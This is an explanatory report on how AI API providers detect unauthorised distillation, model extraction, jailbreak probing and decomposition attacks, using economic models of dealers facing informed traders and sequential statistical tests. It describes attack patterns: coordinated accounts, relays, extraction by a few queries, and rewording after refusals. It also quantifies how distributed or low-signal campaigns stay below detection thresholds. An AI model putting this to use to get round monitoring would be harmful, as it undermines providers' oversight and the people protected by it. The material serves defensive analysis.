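# Detecting adversarial users of AI APIs: adverse selection, account profiling and their costs

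## Adversarial users and what a provider can see of them

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to AI models over the internet, mostly through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. The provider keeps the model on its own machines, but some customers buy its answers in order to copy it, train a rival model on them without permission, or search for ways past its safeguards. To detect these adversarial users, a provider must pick them out from a far larger number of ordinary customers, many of whom send very similar requests.

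Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt typical of many that the company saw. It begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights with the full reasoning behind them. A consultant might write the same prompt for ordinary work. But when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, the answers amount to a training set for another model.

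Two people can send the same request for different reasons, and, as *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) points out, the text alone cannot show the difference. Human judges also struggle to decide how to treat such requests. In that paper's user study, 34.7% of the answers about an ambiguous request related to cyber attacks leaned towards refusing it, and 42.1% were neutral or unsure.

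### Three kinds of adversarial user

Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, and most of it is unobjectionable. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how providers distil their own large models into cheaper ones and how OpenAI offers tools that let business customers do the same. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, according to the legal research group LawAI. A distiller counts as an adversarial user if they lack the owner's permission. Many providers forbid distillation in their terms of service, *Securing AI Systems* (2025) notes, but the rule may often be broken. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that most startups and smaller research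 groups have very likely distilled to some degree from Claude, GPT or Gemini, and that the complaint against a few Chinese laboratories is more about how they got access. If Lambert is right, the number of adversarial distillers depends heavily on which uses a provider counts as adversarial.

A distiller wants many answers across the skills it hopes to transfer. CNAS lists four jobs it may give the stronger model: writing synthetic training examples, writing out chains of reasoning, cleaning data, and grading another model's answers. Cleaning and grading look much like the document processing that ordinary firms pay for. The three campaigns in Anthropic's account ran from 150,000 to 13 million exchanges, and a later one reached 151 million, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). But the first three together used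 about 24,000 accounts and averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy software developer could plausibly send. Some of the requests may even have been written by real customers. Internazionale also reports Anthropic's allegation that two companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, passed their own customers' live conversations through Claude and trained on the responses.

Model extraction is the wider term for copying a model's abilities by querying it. Unauthorised distillation is its main form today, but other extractors target something narrower, such as a single classifier, knowledge of one field, or part of a model's internal parameters. They usually try to use as few queries as possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces this work to Tramèr and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that many commercial prediction services returned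 enough information, such as confidence values, for an outsider to copy simple models efficiently.

In the simplest case, a customer may need only a few queries to copy a model. Logistic regression, a standard yes-or-no classifier, multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability. If the service returns the exact probability, the customer can convert it back into the total. Each query then gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitably chosen queries recover the whole model, or 101 queries for a classifier with 100 inputs.

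Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for extracting an entire large language model, and attackers who extract language models rely on larger batches of text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes attacks whose queries come from encyclopedia-like passages, reading-comprehension questions or medical questions. A researcher testing a model on a public benchmark sends much the same material.

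Jailbreak probing means trying many prompts to find one that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The prober needs only one success, which can take anywhere from a handful of queries to many thousands, depending on luck and the strength of the safeguard. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies repeated attempts to get round refusals as misuse of an application, and extraction and distillation as theft of the model. Probing typically leaves a trace of repeated refusals, each followed by a rewording. A nurse who rewords a question about overdoses after the model wrongly refuses it leaves the same trace.

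Some users get past safeguards without meeting any refusals. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study harmful tasks that a user can split into requests a model would reasonably answer. Their 91 test tasks needed 365 requests, about four per task. A provider can detect many distillers by their volume of requests, but not someone who needs only four answers. The categories of adversarial users also overlap, since a distiller may use jailbreak prompts to extract reasoning that the provider hides.

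### What a provider can observe

A provider can find some evidence of adversarial use in a single request, some only in an account's history, and some only by comparing accounts.

| Signal | Where it belongs | Pattern that may raise suspicion | Ordinary source of the same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of requests | Request; group, when accounts share a template | One template aimed at a narrow skill | A firm processing thousands of similar files |
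| Refusals | Request; account, once counted over time | Refusal, rewording, refusal | A professional with a sensitive but proper question |
| Volume and timing | Account; group, when accounts move together | Maximum use from the first day; synchronised traffic | A product launch; a class with a deadline |
| Payment | Account; group, when accounts share a card | One card behind many accounts | An employer paying for its staff |
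| Network and device data | Request; account; group, when accounts share an address or machine | Location at odds with the billing address | A traveller, or a university network |
| Declared identity | Account | A claimed purpose that does not fit the usage | A small company that has changed its product |

CNAS sorts such evidence into prompt, identity, network and behavioural signals. A 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*, recommends watching all four, as well as new accounts that go straight to maximum use and the ratio of usage to subscriptions. Zhang and colleagues add finer measurements that a monitor can log, including the cost of serving each user, the number of near-duplicate prompts, and a safety score for each turn of a conversation. A steady decline in that score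 may matter more than any single value.

Prompts may show what an account is collecting, but payment details and request metadata can identify who is behind it far more precisely. Anthropic noticed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing in the traffic it attributed to DeepSeek, and says it then used request metadata to trace the accounts to particular researchers at the company. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

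How much of this a provider can see depends on how the request reaches the model. If a customer uses the provider's own API, the provider can see all four of CNAS's categories. If the customer uses the same model through a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, the request goes to that company, whose privacy commitments may keep the model's developer from seeing it. A relay, which is a reseller that passes many customers' requests through accounts it controls, replaces their identities and network addresses with its own and mixes their behaviour together. CNAS notes that a relay can't conceal the prompts, because the model has to process them to answer.

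Every group-level entry in the table assumes that the provider can link accounts to one operator through payment, network or device data. Sun and colleagues distinguish the requests that a service can associate with each other from the requests whose answers end up with one party. A group linked by the service may contain unrelated people, and one party may be behind several groups. They imagine two worlds in which the service receives the same requests, in the same order, from the same visible groups, but the groups pool their answers afterwards in only one of them. A monitor that has access only to the requests and the groups must act identically in both. To tell the worlds apart, the provider needs other evidence, such as reliable proof of identity.

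A provider can also group requests by content. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a stateful monitor, which stores earlier requests and evaluates new ones alongside them. It groups similar material from many accounts before checking whether, taken together, it amounts to misuse. This can catch an operator whose accounts have no card or address in common. It also picks up benign coordination, where ordinary users behave similarly for a shared reason, such as students doing the same homework.

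### How to score a test

Suppose a provider tests all 100,000 of its accounts, of which 100 are adversarial. These counts are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accounts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate accounts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of accounts that are adversarial, here 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate, also known as power or the true-positive rate, is the share of adversarial accounts that the test flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are adversarial, here only 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, because legitimate accounts are so numerous. A provider can only estimate its base rate, since it doesn't know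 how many adversarial accounts it has missed, so its estimate of precision is also uncertain unless someone investigates the flagged accounts one by one.

The number of false alarms depends on the unit being tested as well as on the false-positive rate. Liu and colleagues test windows of traffic, where a window can hold the queries of one account, of a group of accounts, or of the whole service over a short period. They cap the false-positive rate and look for the highest detection rate under that cap, for windows in which an attacker wrote all or only some of the queries. A false-positive rate of 1% means a false alarm roughly every four days if each window is an hour of total traffic, or 999 wrongly suspected customers in the example above if each window is one account.

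The error rate also depends on which legitimate users are counted. Sun and colleagues count errors separately for two kinds of harmless requests, with a limit of 1% for those that ask for the same thing as an attacker and 0.5% for unrelated background requests. An average over all users can be low even when most of the errors fall on a small group, such as security researchers, whose work resembles an attack.

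### Adverse selection, and why dealers are relevant

Adverse selection is the loss a seller suffers because the customers most eager for an offer are those it costs most to serve. In insurance, the usual example, this happens because buyers know something the insurer doesn't. A dental insurer that can't tell good teeth from bad might charge everyone $300 a year, when half its customers cost it $100 and the other half cost $500. People with good teeth realize they are overpaying and leave, and the insurer then loses $200 a year on each customer who remains. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts the same problem in insurance for AI agents, where two products may look alike to the insurer although only one has strong safeguards.

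A distiller seems to fit this description, paying the same price per answer as everyone else but getting much more out of each one. Existing economic work comes close to this case but doesn't quite cover it. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies adverse selection to AI subscriptions, on the grounds that people who choose a $200-a-month plan are heavier users than a random sample would be. In its simulations, mixing light and heavy users while holding the average cost roughly constant raised the average loss in the worst 1% of periods by only 2% to 4%, because a usage cap limits how much any one subscriber can cost. But the paper deals with customers who are expensive rather than hostile, and a cap gives less protection against a distiller, because the main damage comes from the rival model and not the computing bill.

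Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, study distillation through economic theory and are, to their knowledge, the first to do so. In their model, a competitor buys answers from an established firm at the list price, and each additional purchase improves the competitor's AI model by less than the one before. When the chance of detection grows with the amount distilled, a large enough penalty deters distillation entirely. Raising the price is less dependable. In the special case where users' concern for quality is spread evenly, a higher price increases the amount distilled up to a threshold, and reduces it only beyond that. But the firm in this model faces one known competitor, whereas a real provider has many customers whose purposes it can't see. Nobody appears to have modelled adversarial users of AI the way financial theory models better-informed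 customers.

A market maker is a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell an asset at posted prices, and a bookmaker does something similar with bets. Both lose money to informed traders, customers who know more than they do about what the asset or bet is worth. Sandmark's *Toxic Flow*, an article on a financial news site, contrasts casinos, which remove such customers, with market makers in traditional markets, who have to trade with anyone and end up trading most with the best informed. These businesses have long had to work out how much to charge a customer they can't identify, how quickly a customer's record becomes informative, and when to stop serving someone, and an AI provider faces versions of the same problems.

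The analogy needs testing at each step. A dealer soon learns whether a customer was informed, because the market price moves after the trade. A provider may wait months for comparable evidence, or never get it. Anthropic could check its suspicions about MiniMax against that company's published product plans, but the typical suspicious account has none. A dealer also loses on an informed trade immediately, whereas a distiller pays the list price for every answer, which Sen and colleagues count as income for the established firm. That firm loses later, when the distiller's model starts taking its customers.

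## How market makers price the risk of better-informed customers

A market maker buys an asset at one price, the bid, and sells it at a slightly higher one, the ask. The gap, called the spread, lets the market maker survive among customers who know more. Jack Treynor set out the idea in *The Only Game in Town* (1971, reprinted 1995), which first appeared under the pseudonym Walter Bagehot, according to *In Memoriam Treynor*. The market maker's gains from people who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash, have to cover its losses to informed traders. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early statement that a wider spread helps in two ways, because the market maker loses less on each informed trade and earns more on each ordinary one.

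Hidden information can also stop trade altogether. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows this with used cars. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 50% more to buyers. Both sides could gain from the sale of every car. But buyers can't see the quality, and at any price p only the owners of cars worth less than p will sell. Those cars are worth p/2 on average to their owners and 3p/4 to buyers, so buyers won't pay p, whatever p is. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money that buyers lose to cheats.

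### Deriving the spread

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, formalized Treynor's idea. In their model, customers arrive anonymously, one at a time, and each may buy one unit, sell one unit or leave. The dealer has no running costs, and competition pushes the expected profit on every trade to zero. Any spread must therefore come from the risk that the customer knows more than the dealer.

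Take an asset that is worth either $1 or nothing, with equal chance. A share m of traders know which, and the others buy or sell at random. If the asset is worth $1, all the informed traders buy and so do half of the rest, so the next customer buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2, which is (1 + m)/2. If the asset is worthless, only ordinary traders buy, and the probability is (1 − m)/2. Since the two cases were equally likely at the start, the chance that the asset is worth $1, given that someone has just bought it, is

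(1 + m)/2 ÷ [(1 + m)/2 + (1 − m)/2] = (1 + m)/2.

This is also the asset's expected value in dollars after a purchase, so a dealer who sets the ask there breaks even. The same steps for a sale give a bid of (1 − m)/2, so the spread is m. The dealer has already priced in what a trade would reveal and so has no reason to regret it when it happens.

With m = 0.1, the ask is 55 cents and the bid is 45 cents. Of every 1,000 traders, 100 are informed and gain 45 cents each, either by buying a $1 asset for 55 cents or by selling a worthless one for 45, so the dealer loses $45 to them. The other 900 lose 5 cents each on average, because they pay 55 cents or accept 45 for an asset worth 50 on average, so the dealer gains $45 from them. The dealer breaks even, and the spread transfers money from ordinary traders to informed ones.

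The dealer also learns about the asset from each trade. After one purchase, the dealer puts the chance of the high value at 55% and raises the bid to 50 cents and the ask to about 60 cents. Further purchases raise the quotes, and sales lower them. Glosten and Milgrom calculate that doubling the informed share from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the spread at first, but also cuts the time the market needs to absorb the information to about a quarter, because informed traders reveal what they know by trading on it.

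The example so far assumes that ordinary traders will trade whatever the price. Suppose instead that their personal valuations of the asset are distributed evenly between $0 and $1. A wider spread now drives some of them away, and the dealer must recover losses from those who remain. The break-even spread becomes m/(1 − m), where m is the informed share of traders. It is 11 cents when 10% of traders are informed and 43 cents when 30% are. At 50% it reaches $1 and nobody trades. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, with a stock worth either 1 or 11, buying can stop when only 30% of traders are informed.

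A market that closes in this way tends to stay closed, because without trades the dealer learns nothing. Glosten and Milgrom attribute part of the harm to the requirement that the dealer break even on every trade. If the dealer could lose money on some trades and earn it back on others, the market could stay open and everyone could be better off.

### When the dealer knows the customer

A dealer who recognises customers can keep a record of each one. Suppose that 1% of customers are informed and win on every trade, while the rest win half the time. Before any trades, the odds that a given customer is informed are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule tells the dealer to multiply these odds, after each result, by the probability of that result for an informed customer divided by its probability for an ordinary one. For a win, that is 1 ÷ 1/2, or 2. Ten wins in a row therefore give

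odds = (1/99) × 2¹⁰ = 1,024/99,

which is a probability of 1,024/1,123, or about 91%. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 100,000 customers, 1,000 are informed and all of them win their first ten trades, while about 97 of the 99,000 ordinary customers do so by luck.

In the simple model above, the break-even spread for a customer equals the chance that they are informed. It would start at 1 cent and reach 91 cents after ten wins, which amounts to refusing service. A single loss would show that the customer is uninformed, because informed customers never lose in this example. Real informed customers sometimes lose, and one who wins only 60% of the time would typically have to make several hundred trades to provide equally strong evidence.

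Economists have also studied what happens when customers know that the dealer will remember them. Seppi (1990), in *Equilibrium Block Trading and Asymmetric Information*, asks when a large institution that has to rebalance its portfolio would sell one big block of shares instead of many small lots. Rhodes-Kropf (2005), in *Price Improvement in Dealership Markets*, describes the mechanism, in which repeat customers ask for a better price when they have no special information and accept the quoted price when they do. The dealer can penalise a customer who gets the better price and then turns out to have been informed, so customers who value the relationship have a reason to be truthful.

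Brokers can play a similar role. *What's Special About the Specialist* (Benveniste, Marcus and Wilhelm, 1992) models an exchange where a specialist, the dealer responsible for a stock, has long-standing relationships with the brokers who bring in orders. When the specialist actively tries to tell informed traders from uninformed ones, some participants can be better off, and none worse off, than if all traders were treated alike. The broker knows more about the customers than the specialist does. *Trader Anonymity, Price Formation and Liquidity* (Theissen, 2002) explains that a broker who pushes for the best price on an informed order will get worse terms later, including on orders from ordinary customers, so the broker may prefer not to push.

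Theissen tested this on 40 stocks traded on the floor of the Frankfurt exchange in June and July 1997, where the dealer could see who was trading. Small orders got a better price than the quoted one 57% of the time, and large orders less than half as often. Yet the dealer's estimated margin was 0.035% on trades at better prices and 0.007% on trades at the quoted price. This is consistent with the dealer offering discounts to customers who carry less risk. But discounts were also about twice as common when a competing electronic market had the better quote, so customer risk isn't the whole explanation.

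Customers may also get discounts because they can bargain. Rhodes-Kropf shows that bargaining would produce many of the same patterns, and notes that London dealers gave smaller discounts on stocks with more dealers, which fits the bargaining explanation better. Theissen's margins are evidence against it, because a customer with bargaining power should reduce the dealer's profit. Both effects may well be present.

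Anonymity can also make trading cheaper. Meling (2017), in *Anonymous trading in equities*, found that a reform on the Oslo exchange that hid traders' identities cut spreads by 40% and raised trading volume by more than half. Meling suggests that informed traders may themselves offer prices to others, and do so more readily when nobody can see who they are. This explanation doesn't obviously apply to an AI provider's customers, who don't supply answers to each other.

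### Bookmakers and insiders

Bookmakers face a version of the dealer's problem in which the value of every bet soon becomes known. The economist Hyun Song Shin modelled this problem in three papers. In *Optimal Betting Odds against Insider Traders* (Shin, 1991), the profit-maximising bookmaker follows a square-root rule. If one horse is four times as likely to win as another, a bet on it costs only twice as much for the same payout. These odds understate the favourite's chances and overstate the outsider's.

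Shin (1992), in *Prices of State Contingent Claims with Insider Traders, and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, adds competition between bookmakers. In a hypothetical two-horse race, the favourite has an 80% chance of winning, insiders who know the winner place 5% of the money, and other bettors split the rest in line with the true chances. Under Shin's formula, a bookmaker who breaks even would charge 82.4 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the favourite wins and 22.4 cents for the same ticket on the outsider, compared with fair prices of 80 and 20 cents. Insiders thus add 3% to the price of backing the favourite but 12% to the price of backing the outsider. The outsider's markup is larger because a winning bet on it returns more than four times the stake, so the bookmaker would lose more to someone who knows the result.

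Shin (1993), in *Measuring the Incidence of Insider Trading in a Market for State-Contingent Claims*, proposed using prices to estimate how many insiders there are. Whelan (2024), in *On Estimates of Insider Trading in Sports Betting*, argues that this method mostly measures bookmakers' margins, because it assumes that bookmakers make no profit and so attributes any margin to insiders. For two evenly matched teams and a margin of 5%, the method gives an estimate of 5% insiders even if there are none. Across 84,230 football matches, the match-by-match estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with the bookmakers' margins. The tilt against longshots isn't proof of insiders either, because in Whelan's version of the 1991 model the share of insiders cancels out of the square-root rule.

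Whelan also finds the same kind of breakdown in betting as in the dealer's market. When ordinary bettors have fairly accurate beliefs, they won't accept poor odds, so a bookmaker with too many insiders can't recover what it loses to them.

### Letting customers sort themselves

A seller who can't identify risky customers may still be able to offer a choice that reveals them. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked this out for insurance in 1976. Their method is called screening by a menu of contracts. Suppose each customer has $100,000 of property and nothing else. Careless customers have a one in two chance of losing it all, and careful ones have a one in ten chance. Suppose also that all customers value each outcome by the square root of their remaining wealth, which makes them averse to risk.

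If insurers break even on each contract, full cover for careless customers costs $50,000. Careful customers would like full cover for $10,000, but careless customers would buy that too. The insurer must therefore reduce the cover in the cheaper contract until careless customers no longer prefer it. In this example, they are equally happy with either contract when the cheaper one offers $20,000 of cover for a premium of $2,000. The two groups then choose different contracts, but the presence of careless customers leaves careful ones bearing most of their own risk.

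The burden is hardest to justify when risky customers are rare. If only 5% are careless, a single contract with full cover for $12,000 would be better for everybody. But it wouldn't last, since a competitor could attract the careful customers with slightly less cover at a lower price. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that in such cases the market may have no stable set of contracts. Their model also assumes that each customer holds only one policy. If people could buy five of the cheap contracts, they could get around the limit on cover.

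### From dealers to AI providers

There is no published model to follow, so the parallels below, and the conclusions that depend on them, are inferences by analogy unless a named source supports them.

| In the dealer's market | For an AI provider | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Informed trader | Adversarial user | Partial: the hidden fact is the customer's purpose, not the asset's value |
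| Ordinary trader | Legitimate user | Close |
| Informed share, m | Base rate, or the adversarial share of requests | Close, but the provider can only estimate it |
| Loss on an informed trade | Harm from an answer | Weak: late, uncertain and partly borne by others |
| Spread | A higher price, an identity check, a usage limit or a withheld output | Partial: most of these bring in no money |
| Record of wins and losses | History of suspicious requests | Weak: nothing confirms the suspicion |
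| Market closing | Legitimate users leaving, or the provider withdrawing a feature | Close |

The same calculation applies to an API provider. If a share b of requests is adversarial and each of those costs the provider h dollars, a surcharge of b × h on every request covers the loss. In the dealer's case, b is 0.1 and h is 50 cents, the loss to an informed trader at the middle price, which gives the 5 cents that each ordinary trader paid. A provider with one adversarial request in 1,000 would need a surcharge of a tenth of a cent if the harm is $1 per adversarial request, but 10 cents if it is $100. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, so the formula is little help in setting a price. A more reliable conclusion is that legitimate users bear most of the burden of any form of protection when the provider can't tell customers apart.

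#### No later price to settle the question

Dealers can judge a trade afterwards by how the price moved, which is called the markout, and trading firms use it to score their customers. An API provider has no such measure. It can still apply Bayes' rule, but it has to estimate from investigated cases how much more often each warning sign appears among adversarial accounts than among others. Suppose it believes that each sign is twice as common among adversarial accounts, and that 1% of accounts are adversarial. An account that shows ten signs then has a 91% probability of being adversarial, the same figure as for ten wins. If each sign is actually only 1.5 times as common, the probability is 37%. If the ten signs all come from one ordinary job, such as processing a batch of similar files, they may count as little more than a single sign, which gives 2%.

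A dealer who mistakes a lucky customer for an informed one soon finds out, because the customer starts losing. A provider that wrongly suspects a developer may see more of the same requests, which strengthens the suspicion. The provider can update its estimates with the same arithmetic as the dealer, but it can't be as confident in the result. Whelan's criticism of insider estimates also applies to AI providers, which can't work out how many adversarial users they have from their own prices or profits.

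Glosten and Milgrom's point about closed markets also applies here, because a provider that blocks an account stops learning from it. Since providers don't have to break even on every request, one could keep serving an account it is unsure about for a while, withholding the riskiest outputs, to gather better evidence.

#### One posted price

A provider's list price resembles the quote of an anonymous dealer, who also has to charge everyone the same. An informed trader gains exactly what the dealer loses, so a wide enough spread removes the reason to trade. But a distiller may value an answer at far more than its price, while a small company with thin margins may not. A general surcharge could therefore drive away legitimate users first and raise the adversarial share among those who remain, much as in Akerlof's market. Sen and colleagues' model of a single distiller points to a similar risk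 in raising prices.

Shin's result suggests that a provider can restrict the outputs most useful to an adversarial user, such as exact confidence values or full chains of reasoning, instead of charging more for everything. This works best if ordinary customers value those outputs much less than adversarial users do.

A provider could use that difference directly by offering limited access to anyone and fuller access to customers who prove who they are. Usage limits may separate out distillers, but they do little against someone who needs only a few answers. Adversarial users are also probably rare, and in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, careful customers give up the most for the least benefit when risky customers are rare.

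#### Harm that falls on other people

The spread covers the dealer's own losses. When someone uses an AI model to plan a cyber attack, however, the victims bear much of the harm and the provider may lose nothing. A provider that bears only a tenth of the damage has a financial reason to charge, or to spend on detection, only a tenth of what the full damage would justify. Extra revenue from ordinary customers doesn't compensate the victims. Distillation is closer to the dealer's situation, because a large part of the loss falls on the provider.

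Competition may also reward providers for weak checks. A dealer who quotes too narrow a spread attracts informed traders and loses money quickly, but a provider with weak checks may attract customers who dislike checks, while most of the damage falls on others. A provider or regulator therefore can't use the break-even price in the dealer's model to decide how much protection is enough. Law, liability or concern for reputation would have to supply the missing incentive.

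#### Cheap identities

Seppi's customers behave well because they have a relationship to lose. The threat of losing it deters cheating roughly when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the value of the relationship, exceeds the gain from cheating. Someone who can easily open a new account has little to lose, since the penalty can't exceed the money and effort needed to replace the old one. A new account also has no record of earlier warning signs. Ten signs on one account raised the probability from 1% to 91%, but one sign on each of ten unconnected accounts raises each account's probability to only 2%.

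Only the reward for good standing remains, provided that a newcomer can't get it at once. A provider can begin with tight limits and relax them as an account builds up a history, so that an operator who starts again loses the looser limits. The tight limits also restrict every legitimate newcomer, including those who need heavy use from the first day. The provider can also link accounts run by the same operator, so that a single record follows the operator from one account to the next.

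A cloud company or reseller that knows its customers could take the role of the broker in Benveniste and colleagues' model. The provider would give it better terms and withdraw them if it passed on too much abuse. But this requires a reseller with legitimate business worth protecting, which a relay that exists mainly to hide its customers doesn't have. Favourable terms for large firms also need scrutiny because, as Rhodes-Kropf points out, a customer may have received them through bargaining power and not because it is safe.

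Giving some customers trusted access also affects the rest. *A Challenger to the Limit Order Book* finds that when a specialist serves known customers well, the anonymous part of the market is left with a worse mix of traders. In the earlier illustration, with 100 adversarial accounts out of 100,000, the test had a precision of about 8%. Suppose 90,000 legitimate customers verify their identity and no adversarial user manages to. The base rate among the remaining 10,000 accounts rises from 0.1% to 1%, and the same test now flags 90 adversarial accounts and 99 legitimate ones, a precision of 48%. The provider then has good reason to treat all unverified accounts more strictly, including those of legitimate customers who can't or won't verify.

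## How fast any test can tell an adversarial account from an ordinary one

The dealer in the earlier example updated the odds on a customer after every trade, but had no rule for when to stop and act. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) provides one. Factories could use it to inspect manufactured goods, and a provider can apply it to an account's queries. The same mathematics sets the minimum number of queries any such test needs.

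### Evidence that builds up query by query

Suppose a provider wants to protect its model's skill in mathematics. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found that mathematics makes up 1.48% of ordinary queries, based on a public log of chatbot conversations. The provider suspects that some accounts devote half their queries to it. Such an account's next query is about 34 times as likely as an ordinary account's to be mathematical (0.5 ÷ 0.0148), and about half as likely to be anything else (0.5 ÷ 0.9852).

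The likelihood ratio multiplies these factors over everything the account has sent. If P(x) is the chance that an ordinary account sends a query of type x, and Q(x) is the chance that a suspect account does, then after n queries the ratio is

L = [Q(x₁)/P(x₁)] × [Q(x₂)/P(x₂)] × … × [Q(xₙ)/P(xₙ)].

The test raises an alarm once L reaches 1/a, where a is the highest false-alarm rate the provider will accept. With a = 1%, the threshold is 100. One mathematical query brings L to 34, and a second brings it to about 1,140. Each non-mathematical query roughly halves L, so two mathematical queries among the first five are enough to trigger an alarm. Wald's original version also has a lower threshold, at which the test clears the account.

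This threshold limits false alarms to at most 1% of ordinary accounts, however long the provider watches. A suspect account is at least 100 times as likely as an ordinary one to produce any sequence that sets off the alarm. Its total probability of producing such a sequence can't exceed 100%, so an ordinary account's can't exceed 1%. In this example, only about 0.24% of ordinary accounts would ever set off the alarm. But at a base rate of 0.1%, an account with a ratio of 100 still has only about a 9% probability of being a suspect account.

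Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used Wald's test to detect port scanners, which are computers that try one address after another on a network to find a vulnerable machine. They assumed that 80% of an ordinary visitor's connection attempts succeed but only 20% of a scanner's do, so each failure multiplies the odds that the visitor is a scanner by four. At their settings, the test flagged a visitor after four failures in a row. In a day of traffic at each of two research laboratories, it flagged all 129 scanners that the existing detector had caught. It needed about four addresses on average, while the existing detector waited for 20. It also flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless visitors at the larger laboratory, 29 of which were web crawlers or proxies (machines that pass on other people's traffic). An AI provider will rarely have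 a sign as clear as a failed connection.

### How long the test takes

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each query now adds ln[Q(x)/P(x)] to a running total, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches ln(1/a). For an account that really is adversarial, the average amount added per query is

D = Σ Q(x) ln[Q(x)/P(x)],

where the sum runs over all types of query. D is the divergence between the two kinds of traffic, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence or relative entropy. It measures how much evidence an adversarial account gives away with an average query, and it is zero only if the two kinds of traffic are identical. The average number of queries before an alarm is therefore about

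ln(1/a) / D.

When the test looks only at whether a query is on a topic, and the topic makes up a share p of ordinary queries and c of the suspect account's, the divergence is

D = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln[(1 − c)/(1 − p)].

The table applies this to the mathematics example, with p = 1.48%, a = 1% and a test tuned to each row's value of c.

| Share of queries on the topic, c | Divergence per query, D | Average queries before an alarm |
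|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.42 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 0.110 | 42 |
| 5% | 0.0263 | 175 |
| 3% | 0.00612 | 753 |
| 2% | 0.00084 | about 5,500 |
| 1.48% | 0 | no limit |

An account at 3% sends about 23 mathematical queries before the test flags it, while an ordinary account would send 11 in that time. The test takes longer as an account's behaviour gets closer to ordinary, because D shrinks roughly with the square of the difference. Halving a small difference therefore makes the test take about four times as long.

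*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that any test that keeps its false-alarm rate at a and always catches the adversarial account eventually needs at least ln(1/a)/D queries on average. In practice, a test needs somewhat more. For the account at 50%, working through the possible sequences gives an average of about 4.4 queries rather than 3.2, because no single query is enough for an alarm and the second mathematical query usually overshoots the threshold.

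Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.001% would make the test take only 2.5 times as long, because the wait depends on the logarithm of 1/a. In the earlier example of 100,000 accounts, this would reduce the number of false alarms from 999 to about one. The stricter test would flag the account at 50% after about 8 queries and the one at 3% after about 1,900.

Knowing what ordinary traffic looks like is harder. Agrawal and colleagues show that when there are several types of ordinary user, the type closest to the adversarial account determines the minimum number of queries a test needs. Suppose some customers are mathematics tutors, who devote 40% of their queries to the subject. The divergence between them and an adversarial account that devotes 50% is only about 0.02, so a test that must avoid flagging the tutors needs about 226 queries instead of 3. Ordinary behaviour also changes over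 time. If exams push mathematics up to 3% of everyone's queries, a test tuned to catch accounts at 3% will eventually flag nearly everyone.

The formula also treats queries as independent, so it overstates the evidence when several come from one job, such as a student's problem sheet.

### When nobody knows which accounts to watch

These waiting times assume that the provider knows which accounts to watch. This matters little for a single account, since the provider can test every account separately with a stricter threshold, but it matters a great deal for a campaign spread across many accounts. If 50 accounts each devote 3% of their queries to mathematics, the test needs 753 queries in total, on average, to detect them, provided that the provider knows which 50 to pool. That is only about 15 queries per account, far too few for any one account to stand out.

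Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, work out what this ignorance costs when looking for coordinated accounts on social media. They give each pair of accounts a score, which is higher if the two act on the same posts or links at unusually similar times. Ordinary pairs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and pairs within the coordinated group average some higher value, the signal. For a small group of k accounts among n, no test is reliable if the signal is below

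√[2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)],

and the fast methods they analyse need it to be above √n/(k − 1).

For 50 accounts among 10,000, these limits are about 0.47 and 2.04. If the 50 accounts were already known, a test could detect a signal of about 0.09 by adding up the scores of their 1,225 pairs. A test that checked every possible group of 50 would also detect the coordination if the signal were above about 0.66, but there are more than 10¹³⁰ such groups. No one knows whether a faster method could work below 2.04. The formulas are exact only for very large populations, so these figures are a rough guide.

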